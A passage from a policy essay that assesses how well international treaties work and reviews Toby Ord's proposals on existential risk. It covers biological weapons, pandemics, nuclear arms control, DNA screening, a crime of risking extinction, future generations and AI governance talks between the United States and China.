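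Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that new treaties outside those two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. This is likely because trade treaties give members access to one another's markets, which is not a pure public good, since members can deny it to anyone who leaves or cheats. Nordhaus wants to use the same leverage for the climate.

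The study also found that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to have larger effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large negotiations weaken a treaty because they have to accommodate so many positions. Talks on a United Nations treaty on plastic pollution, which nearly all countries joined, collapsed in August 2025 without agreement on the basics. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes this as part of a wider pattern in which many meetings and decisions have very little effect.

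#### The limits of these studies

Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had any enforcement, and both were environmental, so the finding on enforcement could easily reflect something else about those two treaties. However, the researchers had planned the comparison in advance, in a published protocol called *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not just notice the pattern afterwards.

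Researchers also struggle to know what countries would have done without a treaty. Governments that already intend to comply are more likely to join, which can make a useless treaty look effective. A treaty can also look harmful even if it changed nothing. The studies link the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic credit while expecting few consequences for breaking it. When nearly every country has joined, as with this convention and the Montreal Protocol, researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members.

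Studies found the largest effects when countries signed a treaty, smaller ones when they ratified it, and none when it came into force. Hoffman's team thinks this shows that negotiations change behaviour by exposing governments to pressure and attention. But governments might also sign treaties when they have already decided to change course, in which case the treaty would again only record their decision.

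A result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence that a treaty did nothing, especially with only five treaties in a category. The synthesis gives good reason to doubt that a treaty will work merely because countries have signed it. It is a much poorer guide to whether a treaty with trade penalties and a fund would work, since so few of the treaties studied had anything similar.

### Rosenberg's case for cheap technology

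Rosenberg, a philosopher at Duke University, thinks that international agreement on climate change is bound to fail and that only cheap technology can succeed. Rosenberg first denies that states pursue their citizens' interests, reasoning that well-informed states that did so would never go to war, because they could always settle a dispute with less harm. Since wars happen, Rosenberg concludes that the real decision-makers must be politicians and officials, who serve themselves and respond to the companies best able to reward them.

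These decision-makers gain from breaking a climate agreement no matter how many others keep it, and nobody can force them to comply. Each defection gives the rest less reason to stick to it. Some may not even want the agreement to work. Rosenberg's main example is Russia, which sells oil and gas and might gain farmland and Arctic shipping from a warmer climate.

The remaining hope is an energy source so cheap that people adopt it for their own benefit. But inventing one is also a public good, because others can copy or steal the idea, so governments and companies will invest too little in the research. Rosenberg sees one solution, an invention so valuable that its owner will profit even when everyone else copies it. Rosenberg's candidate is nuclear fusion, though according to the essay it probably won't be cheap and plentiful before the end of the century.

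In the example with 100 nations, the treaty becomes unnecessary if technology cuts the cost of the action from 2.5 to below 1, because each nation then gains by acting alone. If the cost falls only to 1.5, a nation saves 0.5 by leaving a full coalition, rather than 1.5, so a penalty a third as large will keep it in. Technology that lowers the cost therefore makes agreements easier to sustain, and Rosenberg is wrong to treat technology and agreements as alternatives.

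Rosenberg's essay also does not consider that members can hold an agreement together by restricting trade with countries that stay out. An agreement with no penalties does collapse, as in Nordhaus's model. But if companies really control governments, trade penalties could work well, because exporters who face a tariff will press their own government to join.

Solar power is further evidence against a strict choice between policy and technology. The cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Much of the fall came from mass production in China, which grew to supply markets that Germany and other countries had created with subsidies. These governments paid for an improvement that anyone could use, even though most of the climate benefit went to people elsewhere. They acted partly to help their own industries, the kind of self-interest Rosenberg expects,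 but the result came from public policy rather than an inventor's hope of profit.

Rosenberg's advice suits some existential risks much better than others. Cheaper vaccines and pathogen detectors would lead countries to protect themselves, and their neighbours too, without a treaty. When the danger comes from a technology itself, falling costs can make matters worse because more countries and companies can afford to build it.

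## The treaties and institutions Ord proposes, and what has become of them

Ord ends *The Precipice* with a list of more than 50 ideas for policy and research. One country could do many of them alone, such as finding every place where a supervolcano has erupted. Others need several governments to act together, and these fall into five groups based on how they would change a government's incentives.

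| What the idea does | Ord's suggestions | Effect on a government's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pools money | Larger budgets for the Biological Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization | It pays a share of the cost of more safety instead of all of it |
| Restrains rivals | Renew New START and restart the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | It gives up an advantage only if its rival does too |
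| Checks compliance | Power to investigate biological weapons, stronger nuclear inspectors, screening of all synthetic DNA | It has less reason to fear that others are cheating |
| Punishes recklessness | Make it an international crime to impose a risk of extinction | Its leaders personally bear some of the cost of the risks they take |
| Represents the future | A voice for future generations, and new institutions to reduce existential risk | It has to answer to someone who defends people not yet born |

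Governments have adopted few of these ideas in full. Free-riding explains less of that record than Ord's argument would lead one to expect.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It came into force in 1975 and had 187 members by September 2024, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ord wanted to bring the treaty into line with the Chemical Weapons Convention by raising its budget from $1.4 million to $80 million a year, increasing its staff to match, and giving it the power to investigate suspected breaches.

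*Biological Weapons Convention*, an introductory booklet on the treaty, puts the convention's annual budget at just over $2.1 million, less than 3% of Ord's $80 million target. The full amount would be trivial for the governments concerned. If the United States paid 22% of the increase, roughly its usual share of United Nations budgets, it would owe $17 million a year, or five cents per American.

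Governments already spend about this much on policing chemical weapons. In November 2025 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. The decision by the OPCW (2025) also provides for 210 inspections under the treaty's article on the chemical industry. It calls on 32 members to pay overdue contributions, so some governments do leave others to pay, but the rest still fund the inspectors. The biological treaty has a fortieth of the money, but its members have never agreed on any inspections to fund, so unwillingness to pay can't be the main reason for the difference.

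Inspections are also harder in biology. A factory that makes vaccines can make weapons with much of the same equipment, and a few vials are enough to grow a large stock later. Inspectors may therefore miss a violation, and companies that make no weapons worry that inspections will expose their trade secrets. The United States gave reasons like these in 2001, when it rejected a verification protocol that members had been negotiating since the 1990s. The talks ran by consensus, so the American refusal ended them, although several delegations wanted to continue.

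#### The talks since 2022

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with 60 days of meetings over four years. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, when delegations had formally agreed on about half of the draft, according to Richard Guthrie's reporting for the website CBW Events (*Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). By the end of August 2026 they had agreed on 93.5% of it, formally or informally (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The last five days of talks are due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

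The remaining text covers some of the hardest questions. Delegations disagree about whether all verification measures must be legally binding, and about how much say donors should have over the money they give. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out a dispute over trade. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful uses, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help someone build a weapon.

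Even complete agreement would not give the treaty the power Ord asked for. The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to organise international aid, but it would leave verification for another working group to discuss.

Guthrie reports broad support for the draft and names Iran and Russia as the two countries that raised objections in recent sessions. But the United States also withheld agreement on several points in August, including whether non-members of the treaty, such as the European Union, may contribute money. It questioned the wording on legally binding verification too. Eleven months earlier, Donald Trump had told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty.

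Under consensus, a single such objection can block a text. If each of 187 members were 99% likely to accept a text, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them accepted it would be only 15%. In practice, governments consult one another and many will follow the majority, so the real odds are better. But a government that cares little about the treaty can demand concessions from those that care a lot. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) notes concerns in the talks that consensus gives every state a veto.

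Russia has used that veto to keep the treaty's members from holding a substantive annual meeting since 2022, because it objects to the rules on how observers take part. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, shows that the members could not agree on rules of procedure or a programme of work. They ended the meeting on the first of its three scheduled days.

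Members with a complaint can already ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Russia tried this in 2022 with accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten Council members abstained. The accusations were widely disbelieved, but a sound complaint against any of the five permanent members could also fail, because each has a veto.

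Mistrust explains this record best. The sums are too small for free-riding to matter much, but governments that suspect one another of cheating, spying or blocking trade have reason to resist even a cheap agreement.

### The World Health Organization and the Pandemic Agreement

Ord wanted the World Health Organization (WHO) to have more money and power to detect and control new diseases. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk about how the risks had changed since his book, he describes how Covid-19 counts against this hope. He thought the WHO did not live up to the very high regard he had for it before the pandemic. Government spending on biological defence was also weak from the start, although many experts had expected governments to overspend for a while and then lose interest.

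The WHO has since lost its largest contributor, the United States. Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In the order, he objected to the WHO's handling of Covid-19 and to how much the United States paid, saying that China had three times America's population and paid nearly 90% less. Members approved a 20% rise in their compulsory contributions in May 2025, but the WHO still cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

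The complaint about China is about free-riding, and the burden was uneven. But Trump had already begun to withdraw from the WHO in 2020, and Joe Biden reversed the decision when he took office in 2021. American policy followed the party in power, as it did with the social cost of carbon. Domestic politics explains the timing much better than any change in what the United States gained from membership.

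The other WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The agreement commits governments to improve disease surveillance and prevention, but expressly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccination. It is not yet in force, because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products made from them, and it then needs 60 ratifications.

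The annex addresses a free-riding problem. A country that quickly shares samples of a dangerous new virus provides a public good, but it may get little in return. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of bird flu, arguing that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in 2021, other countries responded with travel bans. The agreement would in effect compensate poorer countries for sharing samples, which they now do for nothing, by having participating manufacturers give the WHO access to 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests as they produced them, at least half of that as a donation.

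Governments were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, but a seventh round of talks in July ended without a breakthrough, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). WHO's *Eighth meeting of the Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026) lists a further round for 14 to 18 September. The delay is partly because a dose promised to others is one that a rich country cannot buy for its own people, and partly because poorer countries mistrust rich ones, which bought up most of the early Covid-19 vaccines. Poorer countries therefore want binding terms before they promise to hand over samples.

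### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and let each side carry out 18 inspections a year. Ord recommended renewing it before it was due to expire in February 2021. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it that month for five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed.

The renewal of New START was one of the few items on Ord's list to succeed outright, but much of the treaty stopped working before it expired. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but when the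 treaty expired on 5 February 2026, he called for a new and better one instead. The following week, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

Such a promise can hold for a while if each side prefers restraint whenever the other is restrained. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, and counting those was one purpose of the inspections. Both countries could load many more warheads onto the missiles they already have, so each may come to fear that the other is doing this and act on that fear even if it is mistaken.

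Mistrust over Ukraine and the rise of China as a third power explain this better than free-riding, which had a minor part. The treaty had only two members, so each knew that its own withdrawal would release the other from the limits, and the limits saved both money. China, however, benefited from the treaty without being bound by it. American officials estimated that China's arsenal had grown to about 600 warheads by 2024, still far fewer than America's or Russia's, and Trump wanted China in any new agreement.

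Ord's other proposal in this area is to restart the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but events have moved in the opposite direction. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and in August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by its own pledge not to deploy such missiles.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, written two years before New START expired, Ord already thought that growing arsenals were the most likely outcome. Ord had not rated the existential risk from nuclear war more highly partly because scientists knew of no clear way for a war with the existing arsenals to kill everyone, and larger arsenals weaken that reassurance. Ord also describes a collapse in private funding for arms control work. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, had supplied about 45% of the money and then withdrew. A field that depends on one large donor has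 the same weakness as an alliance that depends on one large member, because the others have grown used to giving little and may be slow to make up the loss.

### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Ord wanted it to have greater capacity for these checks. The agency has inspection agreements with more than 180 states and spends around €150 million a year from its regular budget on verification. For years its members have let that budget grow little faster than inflation, even as the amount of material to check has increased. Every country gains from inspections wherever they take place, so the slow growth in funding is plausibly a mild case of free-riding.

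In the most serious recent case, the inspectors lost access, which more money would not have prevented. Iran had accepted unusually close monitoring in a 2015 agreement with six world powers. Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and Iran began to restrict the inspectors in 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The agency estimated that just before the attack Iran had held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2025 it reported that it still could not verify where the material was.

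Domestic politics in the United States and mistrust on both sides ended the original deal with Iran. Iran had accepted inspections in return for relief from sanctions, but it lost the relief and was still attacked later. Other governments deciding whether to admit inspectors will now ask whether the reward would last beyond the next American election.

### Screening synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that build it to any sequence. Someone who wanted to recreate a dangerous virus could order it in pieces, so Ord wanted every company to check orders against known pathogens. He thought some form of international regulation would be necessary if the industry would not do this everywhere on its own.

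Companies that hold about 80% of the market belong to a consortium, founded in 2009, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. This does a lot to prevent careless sales but much less to stop a determined buyer, who can go to a company that doesn't screen. Even if every company screened, a buyer could keep trying until one missed a disguised order. If 38 companies each had a 95% chance of catching the order, and their errors were independent, a buyer who tried all of them would have an 86% chance of getting past at least one. Companies would need to warn one another about refused orders, which requires common rules across borders.

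Actual screening falls far short of 95%. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 had sent them.

Ord's explanation fits well here. A company that screens orders has to pay staff to examine the suspicious ones and may lose impatient customers to a rival, while nearly all of the safety benefit goes to other people. A government that regulates only its own companies puts them at a disadvantage abroad, and buyers can still order from foreign companies that don't screen.

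A large customer can change these incentives without a treaty. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen, which made screening profitable for any company, American or foreign, that wanted their business. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly. But in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rule within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union. Britain has only voluntary guidance. No treaty requires screening, though an international technical standard has existed since 2024.

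### Making it a crime to risk extinction

Ord suggests investigating ways to make the deliberate or reckless imposition of extinction risk an international crime. He reasons that international law is the natural place for such a rule, because those responsible may be heads of state who are beyond the reach of national courts. The law would have to punish the act of imposing the risk, since no one would be left to hold a trial after extinction.

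The philosopher Catriona McKinnon had already proposed a crime of this kind, which she named postericide. It would cover intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about human extinction, whether or not extinction follows. A president who brought the world close to nuclear war without good reason might be guilty, and so might a scientist who released an engineered virus or a company director who ordered an experiment despite warnings that it could kill everyone.

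The obvious court is the International Criminal Court (ICC). It tries individuals, not states or companies, and being a head of state is no defence. It deals with genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Adding a fifth crime would take the support of at least two thirds of the roughly 125 members, and the new crime would apply only to members that had ratified the amendment. Alternatively, a separate treaty could require each country to prosecute or extradite suspects found on its territory, as the UN treaty against torture does. But national courts generally cannot try another country's serving head of state.

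The most serious legal obstacle is that the United States, Russia, China and India all remain outside the ICC. The Security Council can refer cases from non-member states to the court, but three of those four countries have a veto. Members also do not always enforce the court's warrants. The ICC issued one for Putin in 2023, but Mongolia, a member, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024.

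The word "reckless" raises another problem, because the court's founding statute normally requires a defendant to have acted with intent and knowledge. An amendment would have to set a lower standard for this crime. One model is the definition of ecocide that a panel of lawyers drafted in 2021, which covers wanton acts committed with knowledge of a substantial likelihood of severe environmental damage, even if the damage never happens. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the statute in 2024.

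Prosecutors would also need to know how much risk is criminal. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.3 billion people amounts to 8,300 expected deaths, about as many as died in the Srebrenica massacre of 1995, for which an international tribunal convicted several men of genocide. By that measure, the threshold should be very low. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million risk from an unprecedented technology, and a court could hardly imprison someone over an estimate when experts' figures differ a thousandfold. A workable law would probably have to punish identifiable conduct, such as hiding safety test results or running a banned experiment.

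Nuclear deterrence is harder still to accommodate. It means deliberately maintaining some risk of catastrophe to prevent war, and its defenders argue that this makes the world safer. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Nuclear powers would surely insist on an exemption, and the law would then not cover one of the clearest examples of the conduct it was meant to prevent.

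For these reasons the crime would at first do little to restrain the leaders of the most powerful countries. It could still deter scientists and company directors, who travel, own property abroad and have less to gain than a president at war. The threat of prison would make them bear a small part of a risk that now falls mostly on others.

### A voice for future generations

Ord's list also calls for institutions that represent future generations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea in a 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, Ord advised on that report and urged the UN not to treat "future generations" as another name for young people. Guterres could only make proposals for the member states to decide on.

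In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding. It notes Guterres's proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations but does not establish the post. The states also did not act on his suggestion to turn the Trusteeship Council, a UN body that has had no work since 1994, into a forum that would act on behalf of future people.

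The result is probably so weak because a representative with real power could oppose the wishes of present voters, and no government gains by creating one. Cost cannot be the reason, since an envoy would cost almost nothing. An envoy without power might still draw attention to long-term dangers, as a statistician or auditor can without a vote. But this would do little to close the gap between generations that Ord describes in the fourth step.

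### An institution for existential security

Ord set out a more ambitious idea in an essay for the United Nations Development Programme's annual report on human development, published in *A new uncertainty complex* (UNDP, 2022). He wrote that, to survive, humanity must deal with the threats it already faces, such as nuclear war, and set up safeguards comparable to fire brigades and safety codes to keep the risk low permanently. Ord calls the result existential security.

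Ord notes that humanity has lasted about 3,000 centuries and asks about its chance of lasting that long again. If the risk in each century is r, that chance is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, so we can calculate how low r must be for any given chance of survival.

| Risk in each century | Chance of surviving 3,000 more |
|---|---|
| One in six | Effectively zero |
| 1% | Less than one in ten trillion |
| 0.1% | 5% |
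| 0.023% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 74% |

Even odds therefore require a risk of about one in 4,300 per century, about 700 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. Cutting the risk to 1% would be an extraordinary achievement but would still fall short of existential security in Ord's sense. An institution would also have to survive without decaying for far longer than any government has lasted, or be replaced each time by one as good.

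Ord names four things that such an institution would need:

- **Foresight.** It would have to see dangers early enough to avoid them or prepare, using the best methods of forecasting.
- **Trust.** Both the public and elites in many countries would have to believe it. Ord points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises the science openly and with input from every nation.
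- **Coordinating ability.** It would have to find a path that all nations could accept.
- **Buy-in.** Support would have to be strong enough to create it and durable enough to preserve it, as with a national constitution.

The last two are the hardest. Ord argues that avoiding an existential catastrophe is in every nation's interest, but admits that the burdens would "fall unevenly upon the nations". Suppose a ban on a dangerous technology is worth 50 to each of eleven countries, but costs the leading developer 100 and the other ten 1 each. The ban would leave the eleven 440 better off together, but the leader would lose 50 and refuse. The other ten could pay it 6 each, 60 in total, and still gain 43 each. But they would have to keep paying as long as the technology remained tempting, and each would prefer to leave the payments to the other nine.

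Ord also acknowledges that nations would have to give up some sovereignty, and that there is not yet enough support for this. The hope is that new crises will change minds, as the Second World War led to the United Nations. But the victorious powers joined the UN on condition that each had a veto in the Security Council, and the countries that now create the most risk would probably ask for the same. Covid-19 was the kind of crisis that might have changed minds, but six years later no country can yet sign the pandemic treaty that it led to.

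### Objections to a strong global institution

#### It could become a tyranny

An institution strong enough to stop any country from endangering the world might also be strong enough to rule it. If its rule became a permanent tyranny, that would itself be an existential catastrophe. With many independent countries, people can flee a bad government or compare it with better ones, and foreign rivals may eventually defeat it. A single world government would remove all these checks.

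*Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, a commentary on Ord's list, points out that the list contains nothing aimed specifically at dystopias. Ord gives the group of man-made risks that includes dystopias about a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. That is some 20 times his figure for nuclear war, for which the list has seven recommendations.

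The economist Bryan Caplan tried to quantify the objection in a 2008 essay on totalitarianism. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one.

These are only guesses, but they show that the disagreement depends on how large the other existential risks are and how much a world government would reduce them. If such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, world government is worth the danger only if it cuts those risks over the thousand years by more than 25 percentage points. At Ord's one in six per century, they add up to 84%, far more than the required cut. If the risk is below about 3% per century, they add up to less than 25%, and even a government that abolished them completely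 would not be worth the danger.

Ord does not propose a world government, and a body with a narrow task is much less dangerous than one. The chemical weapons inspectors can demand entry to factories in almost every country, yet nobody fears that they will seize power. They have no army, depend on member states for money, and lose their authority over any state that leaves the treaty. But the limits that keep such bodies from becoming oppressive also make them easier to escape. A government that has decided to build a biological weapon can leave the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice. Designers of a stronger institution would have to decide how much risk of oppression to accept in order to make its control harder to escape.

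#### A narrow group would define the risks

Estimates of extinction risk fall on both sides of Caplan's break-even figure of 3% a century, so whether his numbers could justify a world government depends on whose estimate is used. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in various catastrophic risks gave a median 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on ordinary questions gave 1%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

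Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised a broader version of this concern in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the study of existential risk relied on a small, unrepresentative group of scholars, many of whom shared contestable views about the value of a vast technological future. A definition based on lost "potential" builds in those views, because people disagree about what humanity's potential is. A community that wanted to live modestly on Earth might not regard the failure to settle other planets as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp also warned that talk of extreme danger could help governments justify emergency powers, and they called for more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

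Their objection applies most strongly to an institution that could compel people on the basis of its own forecasts. It applies less to Ord's first three steps, since almost everyone agrees that killing all living people would be a disaster, whatever they think about space. Ord also calls for public trust and input from all nations, which partly answers the criticism. The IPCC, however, earns trust through a slow process. Governments approve its summaries line by line, and its main reports come out every six or seven years. That pace may be adequate for climate change, but a fast-moving technology could become dangerous between reports. The IPCC also only gives advice, and states might be much less willing to accept its findings if those findings automatically restricted what they could do.

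One solution is for experts to estimate the risks and an accountable political body to decide how much risk to accept. Citizens selected by lot could help make that decision. This would prevent the same small group from both warning of a risk and directing the response, though it would not settle which experts to appoint.

#### Looser coordination might be enough

*To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war, we need communities, not just big institutions* is a reply to Ord's essay. The economist Elinor Ostrom made the best-developed case for a similar view. She found that many communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation well without either private ownership or a central authority, and in 2009 she argued for tackling climate change at many levels at once. Cities, companies and small groups of countries can start without waiting for everyone, and others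 can copy what works.

Parts of the record support this. Companies began screening most of the world's DNA orders without a treaty, and America's rule for its own researchers also affected foreign suppliers. Since 1985 a group of countries, now more than 40, has coordinated controls on exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, have spent decades looking for a verification text that all of them will accept. CBW Events reports that some delegates at the August 2026 talks were already wondering whether to pursue the work in another forum. One candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

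Loose coordination works best when each participant's effort adds something, as in disease surveillance or vaccine research. It is much less useful against a country that rejects the common aim. Ostrom's fishermen could watch one another's boats and shun a neighbour who took too much, but no community of laboratories could have discovered the Soviet weapons programme or shut it down. Inspectors with a right of entry might have discovered it, but shutting it down would have required powers that no international body has ever held over a nuclear state.

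## Proposed international agreements on AI and how they could be checked

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. The closest is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which binds the states that ratify it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) says the convention does not specifically address existential risk. Governments have otherwise relied mostly on summits, whose declarations are not binding.

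| Summit | Who signed the declaration | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | None |

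The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the text contained too little on national security and global governance. In the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley, countries had warned of catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. The declaration from the last summit, in New Delhi, was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, which made it easy to sign.

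The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting where governments discuss the technology. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In its first report, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise its evidence.

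All 193 member states could attend the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. In consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Most governments have no leading AI developer to restrain, so they have more to gain from access to the technology than from talks about limits. The mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

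The two leading powers are also gathering supporters separately. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring rapid growth in AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai.

### Talks between the United States and China

The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between these two countries could therefore cover most of the world's capacity to build advanced AI, even if no other country joined.

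American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting mismatched because the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) finds this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was advancing.

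Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls this the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese text calls it a dialogue on AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so American statements about it may not be about systems more capable than humans.

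Trump has been inconsistent about what the talks are for. On the eve of the September summit, he said that both countries wanted to leave AI as it was, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). He also said that governing AI jointly with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

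When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports this remark and Trump's statement the same day that he would not allow strong regulation.

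The most concrete plans come from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Neither country has yet agreed to give anything up. The incident channel is still worth having, because without it a government that sees an AI system attacking its networks might assume its rival ordered the attack. But each side benefits from the other's warnings and may be harmed by giving its own, since a warning admits a failure and may reveal what its systems can do. Channels also fail when relations are bad. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

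#### Controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Trump loosened the rules in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell one of its better models to approved Chinese customers. His administration tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

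*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report by a mostly Chinese group of experts, argues that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and reflect a zero-sum attitude that leaves less room for cooperation. The controls do seem to hinder developers, though. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres.

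American export controls on chips slow China but leave the United States free to race, so they are a poor substitute for mutual restraint. They also make it easier for China to dismiss American concern about safety as an excuse to stay ahead. But the United States could offer to relax them in return for limits and inspections. That offer will lose value as China learns to make better chips itself.

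### What the main proposals would require

| Proposal | What states would give up | Who must join | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | Some information | Any two countries | They can use whatever the members publish |
| Common standards and outside testing | The freedom to release untested models | Countries with leading developers or large markets | They could lose access to members' markets and chips |
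| Conditional treaty | The right to continue when inspectors find the risk too high | At least the United States and China | Members would need to restrict their access to chips |
| Ban on superintelligence | All large training of new models | Eventually, every country that could build one | Members deny them chips and, as a last resort, may stop them by force |
| UN-centred framework | Some control over their own rules | All UN members, ideally | No penalty is likely, since the aim is to include everyone |

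#### Shared research and common standards

Research is the easiest place to start because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. They distinguish between coordination, in which states pursue the same goal separately, and collaboration, in which they work on it jointly. Collaboration can achieve more but is riskier, because one country might gain more than its partner or hide a back door in software that both will use. Even if the research succeeds, no one is obliged to use the results.

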